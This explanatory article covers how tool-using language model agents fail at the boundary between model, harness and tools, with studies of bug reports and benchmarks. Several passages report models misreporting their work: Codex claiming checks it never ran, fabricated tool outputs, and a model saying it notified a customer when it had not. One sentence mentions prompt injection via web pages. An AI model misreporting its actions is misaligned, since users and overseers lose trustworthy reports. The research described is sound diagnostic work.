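# How language models and tools fail together, and how these failures change with model versions

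## What happens when a language model calls a tool

A language model is a program that continues text. On its own it cannot look up a record, edit a file or send an email, so developers give it tools, which are external functions or services that it can call by writing a request in its output. The software around the model, called its harness, builds the model's input, finds these requests in the output, runs the tools and returns the results to the model. A model and its harness working in a loop towards a goal make up an agent.

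Many agent failures don't come from a single broken part. The model writes a sensible request, the harness passes it on correctly, and the tool works as documented, but a customer's record still ends up wrong. Winston and Just, in *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, write that failures in tool-using systems "go beyond failures that can be localized to LLMs". A prompt or tool definition that worked with one model version may also work less well with the next, often without any error message.

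### One request through the loop

Suppose a support worker has a customer's record open and types: "Rename this customer's account to Harbour Foods." Before any of this reaches the model, a developer has described the tool for changing accounts. The formal part of the description is a schema, which gives the tool's arguments, their types and which of them a call must include. In the layout that Anthropic's *Define tools* prescribes, the definition might look like this:

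```json
{
  "name": "update_account",
  "description": "Updates a customer's account.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account_id": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The account number, e.g. 4812"
      },
      "name": {"type": "string"},
      "billing_email": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["account_id"]
  }
}
```

The harness sends the model this definition, the worker's request, and a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Here the system prompt includes the line "The open record is account 4812", so the model can identify "this customer".

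The model has no separate slot for tools. Anthropic's programming interface (API) merges the tool definitions and the developer's instructions into one longer system prompt, which opens with the words "In this environment you have access to a set of tools". OpenAI (2025) has published the complete text format, known as harmony, on which it trained its downloadable gpt-oss models. In harmony the same definition shrinks to a type declaration, with question marks on the optional arguments:

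```
// Updates a customer's account.
type update_account = (_: {
// The account number, e.g. 4812
account_id: string,
name?: string,
billing_email?: string,
}) => any;
```

Special markers separate the messages, and each message has a header giving its role, such as system, developer or user. Otherwise the input is one long string, and the model continues it. With gpt-oss the continuation might begin with a little reasoning ("Need to rename account 4812"). Next comes a message whose header names `functions.update_account` as the recipient and whose body reads:

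```json
{"account_id": "4812", "name": "Harbour Foods"}
```

The model ends the message with a marker that means "call a tool", and the serving software stops generating there. This text is the tool call. Nothing has happened to the account yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, calls this "rather crude in-band signalling". The model writes requests for action in the same stream of text as ordinary prose, and the software tells them apart by markers that the model learned to write in training.

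The harness then parses the body and checks that the tool exists, that `account_id` is present, and that every value is a string. Some serving software prevents violations earlier by blocking any next token that would break the schema (constrained decoding). Without such enforcement, the schema is only a strong hint. OpenAI warns that describing an output format in the prompt influences the model but does not guarantee a match. When a call fails the check, the harness returns an error message and the model usually tries again.

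This call passes. The harness sends it to the accounts service, and the service replies:

```json
{"status": "ok"}
```

The harness adds the reply to the conversation. In harmony, the reply carries the tool's name. In Anthropic's API, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains, it carries the identifier of the call it answers, so that several results cannot get mixed up. The harness then runs the model again on the entire text, including the instructions, the schema, the request, the model's call and the result. The model has no access on this second pass to anything the harness leaves out. OpenAI tells developers to drop the model's earlier reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but to keep that reasoning in the input between a tool call and the next step. A harness that always drops the reasoning will work in plain conversation but do worse with tools.

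On the second pass, the model writes either another call or a closing message, here "I've renamed the account to Harbour Foods." Anthropic's API reports which of the two happened in a field named `stop_reason`. The harness repeats the loop while the value is `tool_use` and exits on any other value. The loop can end before the task is finished, since the model may have hit a length limit or refused. For tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, Anthropic's systems run the same loop, up to a maximum number of rounds. The full record of a run (instructions, model output, calls and results) is called its trace.

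### Every part works and the task fails

The worker closes the ticket. A month later Harbour Foods has received no invoice.

The accounts service stores the record it receives and blanks every field the request omits, as its documentation clearly states. The model's call omitted `billing_email`, so the service erased the address.

Each part worked correctly on its own. The model's call was valid and had the right account and name. The harness accepted the call and delivered it unchanged. The service replaced the record, as documented. But the schema lists `billing_email` as optional, the description reads "Updates a customer's account", and neither covers what happens to an optional field that a call leaves out. The rule for omitted fields was only in documentation that the model never received. The failure was also silent, because the service returned "ok" and raised no error that a person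 or a monitoring system would notice.

An interaction failure is a failure that appears only in a particular combination of components, each of which passes its own tests. A known bug appears in one component alone. If the accounts service crashed on apostrophes, a developer could reproduce the crash without a model by sending it the name O'Brien by hand. The same developer would find no bug in the service that explains the erased address, because storing a partial record when it receives one is the correct behavior according to its tests. The task succeeds with the same model and harness if the service is replaced by one that changes only the fields it receives, or with the old service if the model is replaced by one that fetches the record first and sends every field back.

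Where a failure appears is a poor guide to what kind of failure it is. Companies that host gpt-oss have to convert their customers' requests into the harmony format, and OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* warns that a wrong conversion makes the model worse at calling tools. Customers see what looks like a weak model, but the fault is an ordinary bug in the hosting software, since an engineer can find it without running the model, by comparing the converted text with the published format.

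### Spacecraft and telephones

Safety engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) distinguishes accidents in which components fail from "component interaction" accidents, in which every component may satisfy its requirements. Its example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the lander's legs unfolded during descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal and expected for such legs. The software engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the onboard software shut down the descent engines, and the lander crashed. The legs and software had both worked as specified. Better legs or more dependable software would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had not accounted for how the two would interact.

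Leveson built on the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow but disagreed with part of it. Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are inevitable in systems with many unforeseen interactions and tight links between parts. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that he concentrated on accidents that begin with something breaking, and that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, when designers can also simplify a system or loosen the links between its parts. The objection also applies to the renamed account. A second copy of the harness's schema check would have approved the same call, but showing the worker the record before and after the change might have revealed the missing address.

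Telephone engineers faced a similar problem from the 1960s, when computer-controlled switches let phone companies sell optional features such as call forwarding, and the features began to alter one another's behaviour. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) collects examples. Bob forwards his calls to Carol, who has switched on Do Not Disturb. When Alice rings Bob, Carol's phone rings anyway, because Do Not Disturb does not apply to forwarded calls. In another example, a traveller phones a voice mailbox through a credit-card calling service and presses "#", which many mailboxes need as a command, but the card service treats the tone as an instruction to end the call. This second example is especially close to tool use, where content and commands also share one channel and the meaning of a signal depends on which component reads it first. Zave also insists that some interactions are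 good and criticises most of the literature for assuming otherwise. Agents depend on good interactions, since a developer gives a model several tools in the hope that it will combine them in ways nobody planned.

### Whose fault it is

According to Leveson, a component fails only when it does not do what somebody specified or assumed it would do. Who is at fault for the erased address therefore depends on which document counts as the contract. If it is the service's documentation, the developer is at fault for reducing that documentation to four words. Anthropic's guidance would support this verdict, since it recommends at least three or four sentences per tool, including caveats. If the contract is the schema in the model's input, the service is at fault because leaving out an optional field destroys data. One could even hold the model responsible, since a careful clerk would have looked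 at the record first.

Peter Ladkin made the general point in a 1999 report on classifying the causes of aviation accidents. If two flight-control computers each wait for a message from the other, they are stuck for ever, though neither has failed by itself. An analyst would call this an interaction failure after listing the components and finding all of them sound. If the analyst divides the system differently, the label may no longer apply. Ladkin argues that a system's specification belongs on the list of its components. On that view, the tool description is also a component, and the erased address is an ordinary defect in it.

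The term "interaction failure" is still usable, but it is relative and means little until one specifies the parts and what the tests of each part cover. Sometimes even that is not enough, because people have not decided what they want. In an example from Zave, Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. A call to Alice should reach Carol if Bob is Alice's secretary and is sitting at Carol's desk, but not if Bob is on holiday, Carol is his secretary, and Alice has only borrowed his office.

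A current example is Pi, a coding harness whose editing tool takes a list of replacements, each with an old text and a new text. Ronacher found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes add an invented field such as `requireUnique`, which makes Pi reject the call. The replacement text was correct in the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected. Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when Ronacher continued one user's long session, but not when given a fresh one-line request to edit a file.

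The model broke the schema, but in its ordinary mode Anthropic's API does not guarantee calls that fit the schema. Pi was relying on a pattern in older models, whose calls regularly did fit. Anthropic also has a strict mode that guarantees fitting calls, and switching it on ended the failures in Ronacher's runs, though the mode limits how complex a tool definition may be. By Ronacher's reading of its code, Anthropic's own coding harness, Claude Code, silently discards unknown fields, so the same error would have done no harm there.

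Fault matters less for repair work than it seems. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* calls for accident models that "go beyond assigning blame", and distinguishing symptoms from root causes helps with that. The symptom is what someone sees go wrong, here a missing invoice. A root cause is a condition without which the symptom would not have occurred. The erased address has at least three: the thin description, the service's blanking of fields, and a harness that never compared the record before and after the call. Changing any one of them would prevent the symptom, but changing the service would also protect every other program that calls it.

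### Versions, aliases and retirement dates

In many agents, the developer controls the harness and the tools, but the model belongs to a provider that replaces it on its own schedule. How abruptly a replacement arrives depends on the name the application uses to request the model. The application can name a specific, fixed release, called a pinned version, or use an alias, which the provider may point at a newer release.

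A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a pinned version. Anthropic commits in *Model IDs and versioning* not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. Its older IDs end in a date, as in `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, and the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` was an alias for the latest dated release. Anthropic dropped the dates starting with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a pinned version.

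OpenAI's `chat-latest` is an alias for the model currently used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that it moved to a new release on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An application that called `chat-latest` over those five months therefore changed models four times without any change to its own code. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. It says fixed releases, called snapshots, let developers "lock in a specific version of the model", but OpenAI's *chat latest* lists only `chat-latest` itself as a snapshot under that name.

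A pinned model's behaviour can still change. Anthropic notes that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while its weights stay the same, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI's log includes a more serious case from 25 September 2026, when the company fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier. The model names stayed the same, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

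Pinned versions also expire. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, when the company deprecates a model, it names a replacement and a retirement date, and gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail with a "not found" error. Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms can set different dates for the same model. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, on 30 November 2026. It will next retire Claude Opus 4.5, on 22 January 2027. It gave notice on 23 November 2026, which leaves remaining users 60 days to find out which of their prompts and tool definitions still work on the recommended replacement, Opus 5.5.

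## Choosing a tool and writing the call

In the renamed account case, the model's call was valid and the damage came later. Many other calls go wrong while the model is writing them. The model has to decide whether to call a tool, choose which one, fill in the arguments, and write the call in a form the harness can parse.

### Whether to call, and which tool

*From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), a study of flawed tool descriptions, defines tool selection as a function that takes the user's query and the visible metadata of the available tools, and returns either one tool or ⊥, meaning no call. The model therefore has to choose using only the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, without their code. It can pick the wrong tool, skip a call that the task needs, or write the name of a tool that does not exist.

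A skipped call is easy to overlook because the model still gives an answer. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, how many heavy atoms a molecule contains, and gave it a program that counts them. They worded the task in five ways. Under four wordings, the model called the program and answered correctly. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted the atoms in prose, reached its length limit and got the answer wrong. When the prompt included the program's result, the model answered correctly under all five wordings.

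The full experiment covered six open models and five subject areas, with 504 multiple-choice questions about molecules. None of the wordings mentioned tools. The models called a tool by writing a plain line of text with its name. A model's accuracy under a given wording then follows from how often it calls:

```
accuracy = a0 + c × (a1 − a0)
```

Overall accuracy is c × a1 + (1 − c) × a0, where c is the share of runs with at least one call, a1 is the accuracy of those runs, and a0 is the accuracy of the rest. On molecules, a1 was at least 0.97 for every model, so overall accuracy rose and fell with c. Phi-4 called a tool in half its runs. With its no-tools score of 0.52 as a0 and 0.98 as a1, the formula gives 75%, which matches the measured accuracy.

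They also rewrote the tool description twice and repeated the molecule test with three of the models. The table gives each model's average call rate, followed in brackets by the gap in percentage points between the wordings with the most and the fewest calls.

| Tool description | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% (43) | 50% (27) | 89% (22) |
| First rewrite | 97% (7) | 94% (6) | 100% (0) |
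| Second rewrite | 88% (34) | 64% (30) | 98% (11) |

Instructions that have nothing to do with tools can also suppress calls. One of the five wordings asked for the answer alone. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested, made a call in at most 3% of molecule runs under that wording and in at least 61% under each of the others. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the sentence about output format, the model made calls under every wording. No wording was bad for all models, though. The researchers ranked the wordings by the number of calls they produced in each of the six models, and the rankings barely agreed, so a prompt's success with one model is weak evidence that it will work with another.

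The plain-text interface caused part of the problem. Three models called a tool in every molecule run when they could use their built-in tool-calling format. In mathematics, where the tools were a calculator and an equation solver, Qwen3-8B's call rate still ranged from 24% to 84% across wordings with the built-in format. Skipping a call there is not necessarily a mistake, though, because Qwen3-8B scored 82% in mathematics with or without tools in the plain-text loop.

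Descriptions also affect which of several tools a model picks. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often, without changing what the tool does. Most of the models in that study had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Models have more opportunities to make this kind of error when tools overlap. OpenAI's *Function calling* gives the example of an agent with one search tool for customer records and another for support tickets, and recommends grouping such tools under labels like `crm` and `billing`. It also advises developers to state in the system prompt when to use each tool and when not to.

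### Longer lists of tools

Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets separate programs offer tools to any agent that connects to them. Connecting to a few such programs can give a model a hundred tools. *HumanMCP* (2026) measured how often three small models found the right tool for a query as the list grew. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 98.4% with 10 tools to 88.2% with 100. At 100 tools, GPT-4o-mini also scored 88.2%, and the third model scored 88.6%. The experiment stopped there because of the models' limited input length, and all three are well behind current models.

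*OSWorld-MCP* (2025) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen and through MCP tools. Accuracy and the rate of correct tool use both dropped sharply as the number of available tools grew. This is weaker evidence that longer tool lists cause failures, because the tasks with more tools were also harder and often required combining several tools.

The usual remedy is to search a large collection first and show the model a shortlist, but a list that is too short can leave out the right tool. In *LiveMCPBench* (2025), agents completed 78.95% of tasks when the search step returned five tools and 64.21% when it returned one, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). The paper identifies the search step as the main bottleneck. This kind of error is hard to recognise because a model that never saw the right tool leaves much the same trace as one that ignored it.

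OpenAI suggests making fewer than 20 tools available at the start of a turn, but calls this "just a soft suggestion" and tells developers to measure performance with different numbers of tools. Its models from GPT-5.4 onwards can search for more tools during a task.

### Filling in the arguments

Once the model has picked a tool, it can leave out an argument, invent a value, or supply a value of the wrong type. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers and may receive `"two"` or `"2"` instead of `2`. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects more cases from public bug trackers. In one, from the agent-building framework CrewAI, a model called a tool for asking a co-worker a question without specifying which co-worker. The harness filled in Python's empty value, `None`, the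 tool tried to process it as text, and the user received a raw Python error.

A value in a tool call can have the right type and still cause a failure. In Gemini-CLI, Google's command-line agent, a model wrote a message describing a code change and put backticks around part of it. The message was a valid string, but the harness passed it through the command shell. The shell treats text in backticks as a command to run, so that part of the message disappeared.

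A well-designed schema can prevent some of these errors. For example, using a single argument to control a light, instead of separate `on` and `off` arguments, prevents a call that sets both to true. OpenAI also advises against asking the model for anything the program already has. In the account example, the harness has the ID of the open record, so the developer could keep the model from naming the wrong account by removing `account_id` from the schema and letting the code insert 4812.

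Evidence is mixed on whether rewording the user's request causes errors at this step. Rabinovich and Anaby Tavor (2025), reviewed by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, found that fewer calls matched a reference answer when requests were rephrased, and that much of the drop came from mismatched argument values. But in a 2026 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, rephrasing was among the disturbances that affected agents least.

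### Text the harness can read

A model can choose the right tool, fill in the right values, and still write a call the harness cannot use. LangChain, another framework for building agents, had a component that sent a model's query straight to the database. Some models put the label `SQLQuery:` in front of the query, and developers fixed this by stripping the label. In LangChain's most discussed case of this kind, the harness required lines beginning "Thought:", "Action:" and "Action Input:". When a user connected the model flan-t5-xl, it produced a friendly greeting instead, and the program stopped with a parsing error. Chen and colleagues count 81 comments on the user's report.

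Providers' built-in tool calling prevents only some of these failures. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, tool calls are valid JSON except in some edge cases, but they can still have missing or misnamed fields because only the stricter mode enforces the schema.

### Constrained decoding

For constrained decoding, the serving software first compiles the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules for telling valid text from invalid text. It then repeats these steps for every token, the word fragment or symbol that a model produces at each step:

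1. The model assigns a probability p(t) to every token t in its vocabulary.
2. The software works out A, the set of tokens that can come next without breaking the grammar.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. It picks a token from the new probabilities and appends it to the text.

Step 3 as a formula:

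```
p'(t) = p(t) / (sum of p(u) over all u in A)    if t is in A
p'(t) = 0                                       otherwise
```

Take the booking tool, and suppose the model has just written `"passengers":`. In this made-up example only three tokens have any probability.

| Next token | Before | Allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"` (starts a string) | 0.70 | no | 0 |
| `2` | 0.24 | yes | 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80 |
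| `3` | 0.06 | yes | 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20 |

Without the constraint, the model would most likely have written a string, and the call would have failed. The constraint ensures that the call contains a number, but the number may still be wrong. The constraint doesn't change the relative probabilities of 2 and 3, so 2 is four times as likely as 3 with or without it. If the model had misread the request and favoured 3, the harness would have received a correctly formatted booking for the wrong number of people.

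A constraint can lead the model to invent a missing value. If `account_id` is required and the model has no account number, the grammar blocks the closing brace until the model fills in that field. In OpenAI's strict mode, a developer can let the model write `null` instead by declaring that the field holds either a string or `null`.

The guarantee of correct form also has gaps. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists refusals, which override the schema, and responses cut off at the length limit. The capitalisation of values from a fixed list may also differ from the schema without causing an error. Anthropic's version does not support minimum and maximum values for numbers or length limits for strings, so the grammar cannot enforce them. Willison's *OpenAI structured outputs* passes on a warning from OpenAI's staff that a model can go wrong and print technically valid text until it reaches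 the length limit, and the customer pays for all of it.

Compiling the grammar takes time, so the first request with a new schema is slower. Anthropic keeps compiled grammars for 24 hours after their last use. It accepts at most 20 strict tools per request, with at most 24 optional arguments and 16 arguments of mixed type across all of them, and it abandons compilation after 180 seconds. Each optional argument roughly doubles part of the grammar. OpenAI allows 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 listed values per schema. It makes an argument optional by giving it a mixed type, so an agent moved from OpenAI to Anthropic would exceed Anthropic's limit if a request had 17 such arguments. A developer complains in *Please document allowed schema complexity* that Google's documentation gives no figures, which leaves developers to find the limits by trial and error.

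### One invented key in three harnesses

Suppose that in the account example the model adds a key that the schema does not contain:

```json
{"account_id": "4812", "name": "Harbour Foods", "notify_customer": true}
```

One harness rejects the call, as Pi did with the invented fields that Ronacher found. The account is unchanged, and the model usually retries without the invented key. The user waits a little longer, but the trace now contains clear evidence that this model invents this argument. A count of rejected calls would not show how close the call was to being right, because a call with no account number would count the same.

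Another harness deletes the key and forwards the rest of the call, so the rename goes through at once. This is harmless if the key was meaningless, but `notify_customer` was meant to trigger a notification, which is never sent. The model then reads its own call, with the key still in place, followed by the service's "ok", and may well tell the support worker that it has renamed the account and notified the customer. The error log is empty. A lenient harness can avoid the worst of this by recording every key it drops and mentioning it in the result it returns to the model.

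The last harness uses constrained decoding, so the model cannot write the `notify_customer` key. After `"Harbour Foods"`, the grammar allows either a closing brace, which would end the call correctly, or a comma, because `billing_email` is still unused. If the model writes the comma in order to add `notify_customer`, the only key the grammar then allows is `billing_email`, and the model has to give it a value. The result could be a valid call with a made-up email address. The log would contain no schema violations and no sign that the model had been about to write a different key.

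All three harnesses run the same model, but only the rejecting harness records the invented key, so an engineer who compared error counts would rank it last.

### Agent-reactive bugs

Chen and colleagues call a failure "agent-reactive" if it depends both on a specific behaviour of the model and on how the harness handles that behaviour. They collected every issue opened up to April 2026 on the public trackers of four projects: Codex (OpenAI's command-line agent), Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI. From these 32,373 issues, they kept the 3,037 bug reports whose steps involved a call to a model and that had drawn enough discussion to analyse. Two of the researchers read these by hand and judged 255 (8.4%) to be agent-reactive.

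The most common symptom was a silent error, with 108 reports. In one, Codex said it had started a program, opened the browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic, but it had no access to those tools and the harness had no record of those calls. Another 71 reports described crashes. In 34 reports the user saw an error message instead of an answer, in 33 the agent repeated the same failing action, and in 9 it hung.

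The researchers also sorted the reports by the model behaviour that triggered the failure. The table's second-to-last column counts reports in which developers merged a change to the harness. The last column counts reports without such a change in which a developer said the problem should be fixed in the model.

| What the model did | Reports | Main symptoms | Harness changed | Model blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
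| Ignored an instruction | 67 | silent error (54) | 11 | 22 |
| Gave an unexpected argument value | 62 | crash (19), repeated action (19) | 22 | 5 |
| Broke the expected message format | 49 | crash (21), silent error (19) | 18 | 5 |
| Took a valid action that the harness mishandled | 23 | crash (13) | 2 | 0 |
| Made a false claim about what it did or found | 20 | silent error (18) | 1 | 5 |
| Returned nothing | 12 | error message (5) | 1 | 1 |
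| Overfilled its input | 11 | crash (6) | 2 | 1 |
| Invented a tool or argument name | 11 | crash (6) | 5 | 0 |

The effect of an unexpected argument value depends heavily on the harness. In LangChain, 11 of 12 reports of this problem described crashes, because the framework passes on the underlying Python exception. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 reports described an agent stuck repeating itself. CrewAI often prints the error as if it were the tool's output, as it did in 5 of its 7 reports.

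The two frameworks accounted for 39 of the 49 reports of format errors. Their users connect all kinds of models to parsers that expect one format, whereas OpenAI and Google can design their command-line agents around their own models. The low count for invented names is less reliable, because users see no error to report when a harness silently drops unknown keys. Any other silent error that nobody noticed is also missing from the reports.

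Users and developers often wanted different repairs. In 168 of the 255 reports (66%), users complained about the harness or submitted a change to it. Across all 255, developers merged a harness change in 62, attributed the problem to the model in 39, responded without deciding where the fix belonged in 116, and did not respond in 38. Of the 114 reports where users had written a harness change, 43 ended with a merged one.

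Users and developers openly disagreed in only 19 reports, with users asking for a harness fix and developers answering that the model must improve. Ten of those reports were about ignored instructions. One user complained that Codex had overwritten their edits to a file, and proposed that the harness check the file's version before applying a change. An OpenAI developer replied that the team had tried this and that the problem "needs to be addressed at the model level". So the mismatch that the study stresses mostly involves reports that stall, and much less often disputes about who is responsible.

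The developers have a point about ignored instructions, since a harness has no general way to tell whether a model has followed a request written in ordinary language. Their case is weaker for false claims. When Codex described checks it had never run, the harness could have caught this by comparing the description with its own log of tool calls. The fixes that developers merged were mostly modest: checking arguments before running a tool, accepting looser formats, rewording prompts, looking up tool names in the list of real tools, and stopping endless loops.

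### Ordinary bugs in agent frameworks

Most bugs in agent frameworks are unrelated to what the model writes. In *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short*, Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2026) studied 5,669 bug reports from AutoGen, CrewAI, LangChain, LangGraph and MetaGPT. Five experts labelled every report. The published percentages for causes and symptoms come from a sample of 250 reports from each framework except MetaGPT, which had too few.

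Wrong configuration was the most common cause, at 18.9%. Incorrect use of a framework's programming interface accounted for 13.6%, and interface changes that broke existing code accounted for 12.0%. Errors in converting data for storage or transfer made up 10.6%. A developer can usually reproduce such bugs without a model, by running the same code with the same settings. Output that the framework could not parse, the category that clearly depends on a model's wording, accounted for 9.4%. This figure is hardly comparable with the 8.4% reported by Chen and colleagues, which covers many behaviours besides unreadable output and comes from a differently filtered set of reports.

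The symptoms are harder to compare. Zhu and colleagues classed 76% of the sampled bugs as "incorrect functionality" and only 5.5% as crashes, compared with 51.4% crashes in an earlier study of deep-learning frameworks, the libraries that programmers use to build neural networks. They conclude that agent frameworks tend to fail silently. But their "incorrect functionality" category covers any visible difference between expected and actual behaviour, so it can include failures that show the user an error message and are therefore not silent. Among the agent-reactive reports from LangChain, 37 of 47 were crashes. However, that study kept only LangChain reports with at least three commenters and a linked code change, which may favour crashes because they attract attention.

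Agent-reactive bugs are harder to reproduce than configuration bugs. A developer who fixes a configuration bug can rerun the failing case and see it pass. With an agent-reactive bug, the model may not repeat the behaviour that caused it, so a successful rerun is weak evidence that the fix worked. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest saving the model's exact output, whether a malformed call or an empty reply, and feeding it to the repaired harness in place of a live model.

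## Reading tool results, recovering from errors and stopping

A task can still go wrong after a valid call returns its result. Suppose the developer of the account agent responds to the lost billing address by telling the model to fetch the whole record, change the name and send every field back. If a colleague corrects the billing address between the fetch and the update, the agent will restore the wrong one, because it accurately copied a result that was out of date. The service could prevent this by giving each record a version number and refusing updates based on an old version.

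The harness may cut a long tool result short, and the model may treat the shortened version as complete. A tool can return "ok" when it has changed nothing. The model can ignore a correct result or make one up, and an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that a tool returns. Since the model also decides when to stop calling tools, misreading one result can make it stop too early or continue for hundreds of unnecessary calls.

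In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) separately disturbed the tool's interface, the user's request, the tool's output and the environment in which the tool runs. They tested seven models on 15,456 cases and found that disturbed tool output limited performance most.

### Answers that contradict the tool

If a model gives the right share price, it may have read the price from the tool's result or remembered it from training. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) separates these possibilities by using fake tools whose results differ from what the model probably remembers. The number in the answer then shows whether the model used the result.

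The benchmark has 1,000 tasks, 200 each in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. The model needs a tool in 750 of them. The other 250 are control tasks, which the model should answer directly even though the same tools are available. Each task allows one round of tool use, after which the model must write its final answer.

Four labels describe what can go wrong:

- **Tool-Skip:** the task needs a tool, but no valid call runs.
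- **Result-Ignore:** the model calls the tool but does not use the returned data.
- **Output-Fabrication:** the model calls the tool, then adds details such as a date or status that the result does not contain.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** the model calls a tool on a control task.

A simple program assigns a label by checking whether a call ran and whether the expected value appears in the answer. It can wrongly fail an answer that paraphrases the value, so two language models, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7, also label the trace, and the majority decides. When all three labels differed, which happened in 1.5% of judgments, the program's label was used. The two models outvoted the program in 8.4% of judgments. Agreement among all three, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.69 overall but only 0.53 for ignored results. Soni acknowledges that the two models may share blind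 spots.

The table shows seven of the 19 models in the main comparison. "Clean use" means the model called the expected tool and used its result correctly. The first four columns of figures are percentages of the tasks that need a tool, and the last column shows percentages of the control tasks.

| Model | Clean use | Skipped | Ignored | Fabricated | Unnecessary call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
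| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 79.3 | 19.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 77.4 | 21.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 24.2 | 11.2 | 2.0 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3 | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 98.4 |

Grok-4.3 scored highest, but its lead over the runner-up, Grok-4.1 Fast Reasoning (84.1%), was not statistically significant. Most models failed mainly by not calling the tool, and rarely misused a result once they had it. Llama-3.1-8B was the main exception, ignoring the result in 38% of the tasks where it had called a tool. Both Llama models also made unnecessary calls on most control tasks. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about as large as the bigger Llama, made none, so size does not explain the difference.

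Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B are the same size, so they give the cleanest comparison between successive versions. The newer model scored two points higher, or about 15 tasks, but the confidence intervals overlap widely, so the benchmark shows no clear change. The older Qwen2.5-32B ignored results over six times as often as either of these models, but it skipped far fewer calls and so scored higher overall. It is also somewhat larger, so its age may not explain the differences. A developer who compared only the total scores of the older and newer models would see a modest decline and miss two larger changes, one for the better and one for the worse.

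These scores come from single questions, and the models tested are weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026. ToolFailBench also penalises reasonable doubt. A careful analyst might suspect a real price tool that returned a highly implausible figure, but ToolFailBench counts it as a failure when a model sets such a figure aside.

Soni left GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B out of the ranking because none of their tool calls ran. Even so, some of their answers began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. The software that extracts calls from the model's text may have missed real ones from Mistral.

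### The 20-row preview

A model can also read a correct result and fail to recognize that repeating the call is pointless. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Armin Catovic, 2026) describes a trial at Funnel, a software company whose internal agent answers questions about company data. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or Claude Opus 4.8.

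GLM took 7.8 seconds per model call and Opus took 18.1, but GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task, compared with 11 for Opus, and took 14% longer to finish. GLM executed the same successful database query 113 times in one run and 254 times in another. In one of these runs, it was trying to get more data from a tool that showed only a 20-row preview, and every repetition returned the same preview.

No component had raised an error. The query was valid, the database returned results, and the tool showed 20 rows, as designed. A harness that counted failed calls would have found none here, though it would have found them in the cases Chen and colleagues collected, where agents repeated a failing action. Catovic blames unclear tool contracts and missing safeguards more than the model. Some of the agent's saved instructions also named database tables and fields that did not exist. Opus worked around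 most of these problems, so someone using only Opus could easily have missed them.

Catovic's main remedy is for the tool to distinguish a preview from a complete result. A made-up result that did so might look like this:

```json
{
  "status": "ok",
  "rows_shown": 20,
  "rows_total": 4310,
  "note": "Preview only. Repeating this query returns the same rows. Use export_query for the full result."
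}
```

Catovic also recommends detecting repeated equivalent calls and limiting how much an agent may do in one run. A repeat detector should compare the results of calls as well as their tool names and arguments. An agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished has good reason to make identical calls, and the result eventually changes. A cap of 60 calls, about three times GLM's average, would have ended both of its loops, but it could also cut off an unusually long task that was going well.

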